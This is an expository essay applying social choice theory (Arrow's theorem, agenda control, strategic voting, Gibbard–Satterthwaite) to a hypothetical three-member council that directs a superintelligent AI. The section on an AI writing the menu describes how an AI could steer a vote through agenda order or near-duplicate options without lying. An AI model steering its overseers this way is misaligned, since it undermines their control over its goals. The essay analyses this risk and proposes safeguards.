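Arrow wanted a rule that covers every profile because a group usually chooses its rule before it knows what its members will want. If some profiles cannot arise, a good rule may exist. For instance, majority voting works when the number of members is odd and they all have single-peaked preferences along one agreed line.

Restricting the preferences that a rule must handle doesn't always prevent cycles. Selfish members dividing data centres will never ask for fewer, so the rule can ignore profiles in which they do, but some of the remaining profiles still produce cycles. The proof of Arrow's theorem also requires far less than every possible profile. It works as long as there are three orders that members might rank in any way.

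A superintelligence might know the members well enough to predict their rankings exactly. Its rule would then need to handle only one profile, so independence, which compares profiles, would not constrain it. The economist Paul Samuelson had already defended working from a single profile before the idea was applied to AI.

In 1976 other economists answered with versions of Arrow's theorem for a single profile. These versions require that if the council's members split over two pairs of orders in the same way, the council must rank both pairs in the same way. Samuelson ridiculed this requirement because it makes the council's ranking depend only on its members' preferences. Taking from a rich member to feed a poor one might split a council exactly as taking from a poor member to enrich a rich one would, and the AI would then have to treat the two alike.

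Samuelson's objection seems right as a point about ethics, but it leaves the council with a practical problem. Its members will change their minds and be replaced, so any lasting rule must handle many preference profiles. If the AI may combine the members' wishes in a new way each time those wishes change, the AI is making the choice that the council's rule was supposed to determine.

### Strength of preference

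Rankings also leave out how much members care. Arrow excluded this information on purpose, writing that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another.

Choices between gambles can reveal the relative strength of one person's preferences. Suppose Ada's utility is 1 for Medicine and 0 for Defence. If she is indifferent between getting Energy for certain and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of Medicine and a 10 per cent chance of Defence, her utility for Energy is 0.9. Economists call these numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Suppose the three members' utilities are as follows.

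| Member | Medicine | Energy | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chen | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Energy wins because Ada likes it almost as much as her favourite. But each member's scale runs from their worst order to their best, so it depends on which orders are available. If Defence drops out, Energy becomes Ada's worst order and falls to 0. After the same adjustment for Ben and Chen, Medicine beats Energy by 2 to 1, so the presence of a third order has again decided between the other two.

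Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved that Arrow's result extends to von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities if a continuity condition is added, but not without it. Continuity means roughly that tiny changes in the members' utilities do not cause sudden jumps in the council's. An AI that can only estimate what members want would have good reason to keep this condition, which makes Arrow's result hard to avoid.

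Comparing utilities between people avoids this problem. If one unit of utility means the same for Ada, Ben and Chen, their scales no longer need adjusting when the options change, and Energy still beats Medicine by 1.9 to 1.6 after Defence is removed. Sen showed that measuring each person's strength of preference does not avoid the problem without such comparisons.

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding utilities. Suppose the council, like each member, has von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved that the council's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. Because the council is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility can depend only on theirs. A coin toss between two orders gives each member the average of the two orders' utilities, and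 it must do the same for the council. So averaging the members' utilities must also average the council's, and the only formula that always does this is a weighted sum plus a constant.

Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the weights. With equal weights, Energy wins. If Chen's utilities count double, Defence wins with 2.5, against 2.2 for Medicine and 1.9 for Energy. *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility* derives a similar sum from five assumptions, but someone still has to compare preferences between people to set the weights.

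Critics also question whether a council should treat gambles as an individual does. If Ada and Ben want the last data centre equally, the sum of their utilities is the same whether the AI gives it to Ada or tosses a coin, but many people would think the coin toss fairer.

#### Could a superintelligence make the comparison?

Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* suggests that the constraints behind Arrow's theorem "may not apply to AI systems". It counts the incomparability of people's preferences and the need to give people incentives to be truthful among these constraints, but the second is not one of Arrow's conditions and belongs with the theorems on misreporting.

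Harsanyi thought that people can roughly compare how strongly they want things because they are alike in many ways, and a superintelligence could presumably make these comparisons much more accurately. It might predict what each member would give up to get Medicine, or how disappointed each would be without it.

But part of the question is about values, not facts. Suppose the AI finds that Chen feels everything twice as strongly as Ada and Ben do. Should the council build Defence for that reason? A council that cares most about suffering and satisfaction might say yes, while one that wants its members to have equal influence would say no. Ada, Ben and Chen can all see who gains from each answer. The AI cannot settle this by measuring more carefully, though better measurement would help a council that had already agreed on what to measure.

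Grades need less agreement. Suppose Ada grades Medicine excellent, Energy good and Defence poor. Ben grades Energy excellent, Defence acceptable and Medicine poor. Chen grades Defence excellent, Medicine acceptable and Energy poor. If the council ranks the orders by their middle grade, Energy comes first with "good" and the other two tie on "acceptable". Dropping Defence would not change the grades of the other two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that middle grades satisfy all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades, at least for an odd number of members.

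Grades carry more information than rankings only if they mean roughly the same thing to everyone. A council that uses grades must also sometimes overrule a majority. Here, Energy finishes above Medicine even though Ada and Chen both prefer Medicine.

### When the reasons win and the order loses

Arrow's theorem applies only when a council is choosing among at least three orders, but a council can get into similar trouble over a single yes-or-no decision. Suppose the members agree that the AI should take over the electricity grid if and only if the grid will otherwise fail and the takeover can be reversed later.

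| Member | Will the grid fail? | Is the takeover reversible? | Should the AI take over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member is consistent, but the council accepts each reason for the takeover 2–1 and rejects the order to carry it out 2–1. If each member were equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on the two reasons, a three-member council would get this result 6 times in 64, or about 9 per cent of the time.

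Lawyers first noticed the pattern in courts with several judges. In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved more generally that, for connected questions like these, no rule can accept whatever consistent opinions the members hold, weigh the members equally, treat every question alike, and always give the council complete and consistent answers.

The obvious remedy is for the council to vote either on the reasons, letting the AI draw the conclusion, or only on the order. The AI takes over the grid under the first procedure but not the second, so a perfectly obedient AI needs to know which vote counts. A superintelligence might also remove the disagreement by finding out whether the grid will fail, but it could not do this if the reasons were value judgements, such as whether a risk is acceptable. The danger seems greatest for a document like the Spec in *AI 2027*, if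 a council amended it one sentence at a time by majority vote.

### What writers on AI conclude from the theorem

Riker thought Arrow's theorem showed that "the will of the people" is incoherent, and some writers on AI come close to his view. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) concludes that nobody can coherently define what is best for society without giving up fairness, consistency or the absence of a dictator. This is stronger than what Arrow proved. A weighted sum of comparable utilities is consistent and need not have a dictator. One can object to the weights or the comparisons, but Arrow's theorem does not address either.

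Mishra argues that training on human feedback cannot align an AI with everyone, relying partly on a different theorem of Sen's. Suppose the council must choose whether to give an AI adviser to Ada, to Ben or to nobody, and each member has the right to accept or refuse their own. Ada thinks advisers corrupt people's judgement but trusts herself with one more than she trusts Ben, so she ranks nobody first, then Ada, then Ben. Ben likes advisers and thinks Ada needs one most, so he ranks Ada first, then himself, then nobody. Ada's right puts "nobody" above "Ada", Ben's right puts "Ben" above "nobody", and both members prefer "Ada" to "Ben". Respecting both rights and the unanimous preference therefore produces a cycle.

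Mishra's example, about three statements an AI might make about a political party, doesn't produce this conflict, because one member's ranking satisfies both rights and unanimity. Sen's theorem still holds. Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build AIs for narrower groups. The first recommendation is good advice for a council too. Narrowing the group helps only if its members want similar things, since Arrow's and Sen's theorems already apply to two people.

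Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, accept that Arrow rules out a complete social ranking, but argue that an AI can still follow the parts on which people agree. An AI would be aligned with a group as long as it never contradicted that partial ranking. This seems a sensible minimum, and they expect small groups to agree on more than large ones. But Ada, Ben and Chen don't agree on how to rank any pair of orders, so the AI could pick any of the three and count as aligned. Korinek and Balwit also suggest accepting near-universal agreement, which fills in more of the ranking but can bring cycles back. With ten orders to choose from, each step of a cycle can have the support of 18 out of 20 members.

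Eckersley also favours partial rankings, mainly because of impossibility theorems about the welfare of future populations. He proves that an AI cannot escape a cycle by treating just one of its comparisons as uncertain. In the council's cycle, if Medicine is definitely above Energy and Energy is definitely above Defence, then Medicine is definitely above Defence, so at least two comparisons have to be uncertain. He lists several things an AI could do when uncertain, including doing nothing, choosing at random and asking humans, and says none is ideal. Asking humans would be particularly unhelpful here, because the council's disagreement created the uncertainty.

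Conitzer and colleagues conclude, more practically, that developers should choose a rule knowingly instead of adopting one by accident. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most theorists have moved past the early pessimism about Arrow's result and now study the trade-offs between rules. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to AI training, using conditions like Arrow's to find flaws in existing methods. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that institutions have to keep managing such conflicts because technical design alone cannot resolve them.

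Recent work has also made Harsanyi's approach easier to compute. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes AI models by their effects on each person's welfare instead of by their internal settings. Finding the model that produces the greatest total welfare then becomes a linear problem, which computers solve easily. But a council can begin the calculation only after someone has put the members' welfare on a common scale, and the members have opposing interests in how to do that.

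## Who sets the options and the order of votes

Many committees vote between two proposals, put the winner against a third, and continue until the list runs out. This always produces a decision, even when a council's preferences form a cycle. In a cycle, though, the decision depends on the *agenda*, the sequence in which the council votes on the proposed orders.

Ada, Ben and Chen have three possible agendas, which differ only in which order waits for the second vote.

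| First vote | Second vote | Winner if all vote sincerely | Winner if all look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine or Energy | First winner or Defence | Defence | Energy |
| Energy or Defence | First winner or Medicine | Medicine | Defence |
| Defence or Medicine | First winner or Energy | Energy | Medicine |

In the third column, the option introduced last always wins, because the winner of the earlier vote is the one option it can beat. A chair who sets the order of votes and wants Defence to win only has to introduce it last.

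Ada can prevent this. If she votes for Medicine, her favourite, in the first row, it wins the first vote and then loses to Defence, her last choice. If she instead votes for Energy, her second choice, Energy beats Medicine 2–1 with her vote and Ben's, then beats Defence with the same two votes.

A *sincere* voter backs whichever of the two orders being voted on they prefer. A *sophisticated* voter works backwards from the last vote and backs whichever order leads to the better final result. Here, if Medicine wins the first vote, Defence wins the last; if Energy wins the first, it also wins the last. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between Defence and Energy. To work this out, Ada must know how the others rank the orders and trust the chair to keep to the agenda.

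The chair has the same power if all three members are sophisticated. Each order still wins under one of the three agendas, but a chair who wants Defence to win picks the second row instead of the first. The sequence stops mattering only when the menu contains a majority winner, which wins under any of these agendas whether members vote sincerely or look ahead. A chair who wants a different result must then leave the majority winner off the menu.

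### Orders that differ by degree

Suppose the council decides together how much to speed up AI research and how much more of the results to share with other countries. Each possible order is a pair of numbers, the first for speed and the second for sharing. The order (0, 0) leaves both policies unchanged, and negative numbers mean slower research or less sharing. Ada's ideal is (0, 0), Ben's is (10, 0) and Chen's is (0, 10). When the orders are plotted as points, each member prefers whichever is closer to their ideal.

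The economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 how rarely such a council has a majority winner. According to *Laboratory Experiments in Political Economy* (Palfrey 2005), when an odd number of members all have different ideal points, an option can win only if it is one member's ideal point and the others can be paired so that it lies on the line between the two ideal points in each pair. With three members, all the ideal points must lie on one straight line. A tiny change in one member's ideal point can break this pattern.

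McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when there is no majority winner, a chain of majority votes generally connects almost any two points. The chain can even end, after as few as three votes, at an order that everyone likes less than the one they started with.

| Order | Ada's distance | Ben's distance | Chen's distance | Who votes for it |
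|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), the start | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | |
| (6, 6) | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | Ben and Chen |
| (6, −5) | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 | Ada and Ben |
| (−5, −5) | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.8 | Ada and Chen |

The council ends up slowing research and sharing less, although no member wanted to do either and all three preferred the starting point. A fourth vote could move it to (14, 14), which is closer to both Ben's and Chen's preferred positions than (−5, −5) is.

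The chain uses a reflection method from *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989). Reflecting the current order in the line through two members' ideals gives a point exactly as far from each ideal as the current order is. A point just short of the reflection is therefore slightly closer to both. Reflecting (3, 3) in the line between Ben and Chen gives (7, 7), so they both vote for (6, 6).

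### What holds the chair back

Feld and colleagues point out that the chair succeeds only if the chair knows what every member wants, members support proposals they only barely prefer, and nobody looks ahead. A superintelligence could presumably meet the first condition by predicting what each member wants, but members with superhuman advisers would also be better at looking ahead.

Looking ahead helps members if the chair has to announce the whole agenda before voting starts. The political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that sophisticated members will then never end up with an order that the starting order covers. Order A *covers* order B if A beats B and everything that beats A also beats B. The *uncovered set* contains the orders that nothing covers. Here (3, 3) covers (−5, −5), because all three members prefer it, so any majority that prefers something to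 (3, 3) also prefers it to (−5, −5).

A simpler protection is to make the current order enter the voting last, as Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally does. Whatever the chair proposes then has to beat the current order in the final vote, which blocks the chain above even if every member votes sincerely. The chair can still pick a favourite from all the options that would win that vote, and there may be many if the current order is bad.

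Feld and colleagues also show that a chair has less room to move the result when the members' wishes are close to having a majority winner. They measure this closeness with the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. A single vote can move the result at most twice the yolk's radius farther from the yolk's centre.

In the example the radius is about 2.9, so each vote can add at most 5.9. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be smaller, relative to the spread of opinion, when there are more voters, so a council of three seems much more exposed than a council of twenty. Limiting how much each proposal may change also helps. With a radius of 1 and a limit of 6 per proposal, a chair who has already reached a distance of 30 can move outwards only a tenth as far per vote as one with no limit.

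Shepsle had answered McKelvey differently in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979), in which members vote on one dimension at a time. On research speed the members want 0, 10 and 0, so the middle position is 0. On sharing they want 0, 0 and 10, so the middle position is again 0. The council settles on (0, 0) and stays there. Political scientists call this a *structure-induced equilibrium* because the result is stable only under that procedure. Ben and Chen would both prefer (4, 4), but they never get to vote on changing both numbers at once.

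This stops the wandering, but the result depends on how someone divides the question. Suppose the council votes first on the total of the two numbers and then on the difference between them. The members' ideal totals are 0, 10 and 10, and their ideal differences are 0, 10 and −10. The middle total is 10 and the middle difference is 0, so the council chooses (5, 5). This is much worse for Ada than the result of the earlier division, which was exactly what she wanted, so she has good reason to fight over the procedure.

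### A chair who adapts to each vote

*Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) argues that the limits on a chair's power over strategic voters assume a single type of agenda, and that the chair's influence grows again when every type in common parliamentary use is allowed. A more recent result, in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), is worse for the council. It concerns a chair who chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote, rather than announcing an agenda in advance.

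Their four-option example fits Ada, Ben and Chen if we add a fourth order, Housing, directly above Medicine in every member's ranking. The AI is working on Housing now. The chair has no vote and prefers Medicine, then Energy, then Defence, then Housing. The council has time for three votes, and everybody looks ahead.

With an agenda fixed in advance, the best the chair can get is Energy, because Housing covers Medicine. A chair who adapts can get Medicine:

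1. When one vote is left, the chair proposes the best order, from the chair's point of view, that can beat the current one. Energy would give way to Medicine, Defence to Energy, and Housing to Defence.
2. When two votes are left, the same reasoning applies twice. Defence would end in Medicine, and Housing would end in Energy.
3. In the first vote, the chair proposes Defence against Housing. The members know that this is really a choice between Medicine and Energy. Ada and Chen prefer Medicine, so they vote for Defence, which is Ada's last choice.

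Ada and Chen then vote to replace Defence with Energy, and Energy with Medicine. All three members would rather have kept Housing, though each voted correctly at every step, given what the chair would do next.

Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, such a chair always gets their favourite option if and only if, for every other option, the chair and a majority both prefer some alternative. This condition holds when the council is dividing a resource, and almost always holds when the council's orders vary in three or more dimensions. A chair who can attach side payments to proposals can make the condition hold for any question, and three rounds are then enough under majority rule.

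The proof assumes that there is a deadline. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a chair has much less power when members can always reconsider, and they conclude that a strategic chair would benefit from "inventing excuses" to set a deadline. The result about side payments also fails if any member has a veto. To limit the chair's power, a council could let members always reconsider or give a member a veto, though the speed of the AI's work might make deadlines hard to avoid.

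### Experiments on agendas and committees

Plott and the lawyer Michael Levine became interested in agendas when a large flying club they belonged to was about to vote on the size and make-up of its aircraft fleet. Their paper *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that, within a range of circumstances, controlling the agenda alone appears to be enough to control a group's decision. They did not yet know how wide that range was. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) describes the effect as clear in experiments that severely restricted conversation among members. Council members could presumably talk to each other, and might agree on a way to defeat the chair's plan.

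Committees without a powerful chair are much less chaotic than McKelvey's theorem might suggest. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, Fiorina and Plott (1978) tested what happens when any member can make a proposal. According to Palfrey, they ran 65 committees of five people, who chose a point on a blackboard. Each member was paid according to how close the chosen point was to their own ideal point. Each committee started at a point where everyone's payment would be low. Members raised their hands to propose other points, and the session ended when a majority voted to adjourn.

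Two of the three sets of ideal points had a majority winner. Few committees chose it exactly, but most finished nearby, and the majority winner predicted the results better than any of the 15 rival theories. In the third set, Fiorina and Plott moved one person's ideal point slightly so that no majority winner existed, but the results still clustered in much the same way. Plott later got similar results with committees of 23 to 45 people.

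*Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) complicates this finding. It reused two of the original sets of ideal points but had each committee make several decisions. The results moved away from the majority winner as the experiment went on, which is worrying for a council that meets every week. Whether a majority winner existed still made no noticeable difference.

These experiments show that majority decisions can be stable even when no one controls the agenda. Other experiments gave one member special powers. Palfrey describes five-person committees in which one member could block any proposal. The outcomes spread out along the line between the majority winner and that member's ideal, as theory predicts. In another experiment, the chair made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and usually left the others more than theory predicts a selfish chair would leave. The chair may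 have done this out of fairness or fear of rejection, and an AI that could predict exactly what the others would accept would reduce that fear.

### When the AI writes the menu

In *AI 2027*, the AI gives the President three strategies towards China. The committee has published no rule on how the AI should choose them or who may direct that choice. If a chair asked the council's AI to prepare the options and voting order most likely to produce Defence, the AI could comply without lying or disobeying anyone. Every option would be genuine, every vote would count, and the AI would faithfully carry out the winning option.

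It could also add near-copies of an order. Under the Borda count, Medicine, Energy and Defence tie on three points each. If it adds "Medicine, starting a week later", which every member ranks just below Medicine, then Medicine wins with six points.

| Order | Points before | Points from beating the copy | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Energy | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Defence | 3 | 2 | 5 |
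| Medicine, a week later | | | 3 |

Medicine wins because all three members rank it above its copy, while only Ben ranks Energy above the copy and only Ben and Chen rank Defence above it. Adding a slightly inferior copy of Energy or Defence instead would make the copied order win.

Near-copies have the opposite effect under plurality, because they split an option's votes. In the earlier council of five, three members wanted a port and two wanted a railway. If the menu lists three sites for the port and each supporter votes for a different one, the railway wins with two votes.

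Instant run-off and ranked pairs are immune to this, but the guarantee holds only if every member ranks the copies next to each other. Under instant run-off, when the count eliminates one copy, its votes pass to the other. Ranked pairs considers majorities one at a time instead of adding up points, and a copy only repeats majorities that the original already has. Middle grades are also immune, provided members grade each order on its own merits.

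The problem can arise even if nobody intends it. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under idealised conditions, the standard way of training an AI on people's comparisons ranks possible answers exactly as a Borda count would. Language models also tend to generate many versions of a few basic answers. A menu drafted by an AI could therefore favour one command only because the AI found more ways to phrase it.

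Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies nearest to it, so near-copies share a weight. But the proof assumes that people split almost evenly between near-copies, and our three members all prefer Medicine to its delayed version. If those two orders weigh one-sixth each and the others one-third each, Medicine still wins a weighted Borda count by 1.5 points to 1. Somebody also has to decide which orders count as similar.

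Little direct evidence exists yet on AI systems that choose the options a group votes on. The closest experiments concern AIs that guide discussions or draft joint statements. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups decided how to divide money among charities. One version of an AI facilitator lowered the share going to the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points, and the charity's final payout also fell. The AI did not measurably increase agreement within the groups, so checking only for consensus would have missed the effect. Participants who cared more about the outcome were less likely to prefer having no facilitator.

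The evidence on drafting is more encouraging. The Habermas Machine, an AI from Google DeepMind, writes statements that a divided group might accept. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that it outperformed human mediators, left groups less divided, and weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers. But its task was to find common ground, and a chair might ask for something else. *Agora* (2026) notes that researchers have already proposed using AI to help set the agendas of citizens' assemblies, and that others worry about giving such systems too much power to interpret what people want.

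A council could limit this power by letting any member add an order to the menu and by holding a final vote between the winner and the order in force at the start. Housing would have survived that final vote against Medicine, but not against Defence. The AI could also calculate the winner under every possible sequence of votes, of which there are only 60 for five orders. If the number of members is odd and they vote sincerely, all 60 sequences give the same winner exactly when a majority winner exists. If the winners differ, the members would know that the sequence was deciding the result, but the calculation is only as reliable as the rankings they gave the AI.

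## Misreporting wishes: the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A member who has no say over the menu or the sequence of votes can still change the result by giving a false ranking. Suppose the council uses the Borda count and breaks ties in favour of Energy. This time Ada and Chen both rank the orders Medicine, Energy, Defence, and Ben ranks them Energy, Defence, Medicine. The table adds up the points from Ada, Chen and Ben, in that sequence.

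| Order | All three are honest | Ada moves Energy to last |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 |
| Energy | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Defence | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |

The AI works on Energy if everyone is honest, but on Medicine, Ada's favourite, if she pretends to like Energy least. Ben can't undo this, because he already gives Medicine no points and no ranking he could submit would give Energy or Defence more than three points in total.

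A rule is *strategy-proof* if no member can ever get an order they prefer by misreporting their ranking, whatever the others report. The Borda count is not strategy-proof, because a member can sometimes gain by misreporting. Its inventor, Jean-Charles de Borda, proposed it to the French Academy of Science in 1770. When critics noticed the problem, he answered, "My scheme is only intended for honest men" (Dowding and van Hees, 2006, *In Praise of Manipulation*).

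### A casting vote that hurts the chair

Suppose the members have their usual rankings and vote by plurality, with Ada, the chair, deciding three-way ties. If all three vote for their favourites, each order gets one vote and Ada's choice, Medicine, wins. Medicine is Ben's last choice. If Ben votes for Defence instead of Energy, Defence beats Medicine 2–1. Ben then gets his second choice, and Ada gets her last, even though she has the most formal power.

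Ada can foresee this but can't easily prevent it. If Ben and Chen vote the same way, her vote changes nothing, and if they split, whatever she votes for wins. Voting for Medicine is therefore never worse for her than any other vote, and Ben knows it. She could promise to vote for Energy, which would win with Ben's support. But if Ben believed her and voted for Energy, she would do better to break the promise. Her best move is to give the casting vote to Ben. Chen would then vote for Medicine to stop Energy from winning, and Ada would get her first choice.

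Robin Farquharson described this *paradox of the chair* in *Theory of Voting* in 1969. *The Chairman's Paradox Revisited* (2007) examines a stronger claim, that the chair of a three-member committee does worse overall, not only in selected cases. The disadvantage is small if everyone votes strategically. For any ranking the chair might have, the other two members can have 36 combinations of rankings. The chair gets her favourite in 22 of them, while each of the others gets theirs in 23 on average, provided that those two coordinate when both rank the chair's favourite last.

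Other members may also exploit a chair less than they could. In two experiments on small committees, Granic and Wagner (2019, *Where Power Resides in Committees*) found that chairs with a tie-breaking vote had more real control over results than rational-choice theory predicts. The legitimacy of the chair's position affected how the other members voted.

Ada never gains by misreporting under this rule. Bonanno's *Misrepresentation of Preferences* proves this for an equivalent rule that counts one of three votes as 1.5. But a rule is strategy-proof only if no member can gain by misreporting, and Ben still can.

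### The theorem

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that rank all the orders, so rules that only pick a winner might still have worked. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that no such rule meets all of the following conditions.

Suppose a council has at least two members and chooses among at least three orders, using a rule that names exactly one winner for every profile of strict rankings. If the rule is strategy-proof and picks an order whenever every member ranks it first, then it has a dictator, a member whose first choice always wins.

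A strategy-proof rule automatically meets the condition about unanimous first choices if every order wins in at least one profile. If Medicine wins in some profile and the members change their rankings one at a time to put it first, Medicine must keep winning. Otherwise, the member whose change made it lose would now rank it first and could make Medicine win again by reporting their old ranking.

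For two members and three orders, Bonanno counts more than 282 billion rules that choose an order whenever both members rank it first. Only two are strategy-proof, one that always picks Ada's favourite and one that always picks Ben's.

### A proof for two members and three orders

The proof below uses Bonanno's grid of all 36 profiles. Each ranking is abbreviated by its initials, so "MED" stands for Medicine, Energy, Defence. The letters in the grid mark the 12 profiles in which both members have the same favourite, which must win. The numbers mark the profiles the proof examines.

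| Ada's report | Ben: MED | Ben: MDE | Ben: EMD | Ben: EDM | Ben: DME | Ben: DEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MED | M | M | | 1 | | |
| MDE | M | M | | | | |
| EMD | | | E | E | | 2 |
| EDM | | | E | E | 4 | 3 |
| DME | | | | 5 | D | D |
| DEM | | | 7 | 6 | D | D |

In profile 1, Defence cannot win. If it did, Ada could report Energy as her favourite and get Energy, which she prefers to Defence. So the winner is Medicine or Energy. Suppose it is Medicine.

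If an order wins when Ada ranks it first and Ben ranks it last, it wins whenever Ada ranks it first. The rest of the proof depends on this. Ben would prefer any other result, so he would change his report if that could change the result. If the order lost when Ada still ranked it first but swapped the other two, she would switch to the report that makes it win. Ben ranks Medicine last in profile 1, so Medicine wins in every cell of the top two rows.

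1. In profile 2, Defence cannot win, because Ada could report Medicine first and get it, and she prefers it to Defence. Medicine cannot win, because Ben could report Energy first and get that. So Energy wins.
2. In profile 3, Energy wins, since otherwise Ada could get it by reporting EMD, as in profile 2.
3. In profile 4, Defence cannot win, because Ben could then get it in profile 3 by reporting DME. Medicine cannot win, because Ada could report Defence first and get it, and she prefers it to Medicine. So Energy wins.

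Ben ranks Energy last in profile 4, so Energy wins whenever Ada ranks it first. The same three steps with Energy and Defence swapped, using profiles 5, 6 and 7 in place of 2, 3 and 4, show that Defence wins whenever Ada ranks it first. Ada therefore always gets her first choice.

If Energy wins in profile 1, Ben is the dictator. Energy must also win when Ada reports MED and Ben reports EMD, because otherwise Ben could get Energy by reporting EDM. Suppose Ada now reports MDE while Ben still reports EMD. Medicine cannot win, because Ada could then have got it by reporting MDE when her true ranking was MED. Defence cannot win, because Ben could get Medicine, which he prefers to Defence, by ranking it first. So Energy wins although Ada ranks it last, and the earlier argument applies with the two members' roles exchanged.

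### Larger councils

*Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (Demuynck, 2026) proves the two-member case for any number of orders and then adds members one at a time. To add Chen, the proof treats Ada and Ben as a single voter who submits one ranking for both. This merged rule is still strategy-proof, because Ada and Ben could switch to a false ranking one after the other, and neither switch could produce a result that their shared true ranking puts higher. The merged rule has only two voters, so one of them is a dictator.

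If the dictator is Chen, Chen's favourite wins whenever Ada and Ben agree, and it must also win when they disagree. Suppose Chen's favourite is Medicine but Energy wins when Ada and Ben submit different rankings. If Ben's ranking puts Medicine above Energy, he would gain by copying Ada's report. If it puts Energy above Medicine, then an Ada who truly shared Ben's ranking would gain by submitting the different ranking instead. Either way, the rule would not be strategy-proof.

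If the dictator is the merged voter, fixing Chen's ranking leaves a strategy-proof rule for Ada and Ben, so one of them dictates. If Chen could transfer that power from Ada to Ben by changing a report, Chen would do so whenever Chen preferred Ben's favourite to Ada's. So the same person must dictate for every ranking Chen might report. Repeating the argument covers a council of any size.

The theorem guarantees only that some voter can gain by misreporting in at least one profile. Bednay, Moskalenko and Tasnádi (2018), in *Dictatorship versus manipulability*, warn that reducing the number of such profiles can bring a rule closer to dictatorship. The rule with the fewest is therefore not necessarily the best choice for a council.

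### Talks, scores and free-form requests

Instead of submitting rankings, a council's members could negotiate for a week, give each order a score, or tell the AI in their own words what they want and let it decide. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) proves a more general theorem that covers all of these methods. It applies to game forms, which Gibbard defined as "any scheme which makes an outcome depend on individual actions" (quoted in Vlek, *Allan Gibbard*). The actions can be ballots, speeches, bids or answers to an interviewer. If chance plays no part and there are at least three possible results, only a dictatorial scheme guarantees every member a course of action that is best whatever the others do.

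The link to the theorem about rankings is the *revelation principle*. Suppose some elaborate talks did give each member a best course of action for every ranking they might have. The council could then replace the talks with a machine that collects the members' rankings and carries out each member's best course for them. Nobody would gain by misreporting their ranking, because the machine would then follow a course suited to a different ranking. The machine would therefore be a strategy-proof rule based on rankings, so if at least three results are possible, it must have a dictator, and so must the talks it replaced.

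Letting members report more than a ranking doesn't stop them from gaining by misreporting. In the Borda example, suppose members score each order from 0 to 10. Ada and Chen honestly give Medicine 10, Energy 9 and Defence 0, while Ben gives them 0, 10 and 5. Energy beats Medicine by 28 to 20. If Ada lowers her score for Energy to 0, Medicine wins by 20 to 19.

Giving each member a loyal AI adviser that votes on their behalf doesn't help either. Suppose that, in the council where Ada has the casting vote, the advisers can see each other's instructions, vote as cleverly as possible, and take no new instructions once voting starts. If all three members are honest with their advisers, Defence wins. If Ada falsely tells hers that Energy is her favourite, both her adviser and Ben's vote for Energy, and it wins. Ada prefers Energy to Defence, so she gains by deceiving her own adviser.

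The general theorem applies even if the AI asks no questions and only watches what members do, as long as they can choose their behaviour with the result in mind. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning human preferences, warns that people who label data for AI training may choose their labels this way if they expect to benefit. The theorem would not apply to an AI that learned members' wishes from something they couldn't control.

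Gibbard's result also allows procedures in which honesty is a member's best choice given what they expect the others to do. If those expectations are wrong, honesty may not be the best choice.

### Which assumptions can the council drop?

With only two possible orders, simple majority voting is strategy-proof, because a vote for the order you like less can only help it win. Splitting a larger choice into a series of two-way votes doesn't keep it strategy-proof, because the series can still end in three or more ways. In the earlier agenda example, Ada gained by voting for her second choice. Limiting the whole decision to two orders would prevent this, but would give great power to whoever picked the two.

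The theorem also assumes that members may hold and report any ranking. If their wishes are single-peaked, for example, there are strategy-proof rules without a dictator. But the rule must also prevent members from reporting rankings that don't fit the assumed pattern. In *Reflections on the Significance of Misrepresenting Preferences*, Nurmi discusses Campbell and Kelly's theorem that choosing the majority winner is strategy-proof as long as every profile has one. He objects that this condition excludes the most obvious way to manipulate such a rule, which is to report a ranking that leaves no majority winner.

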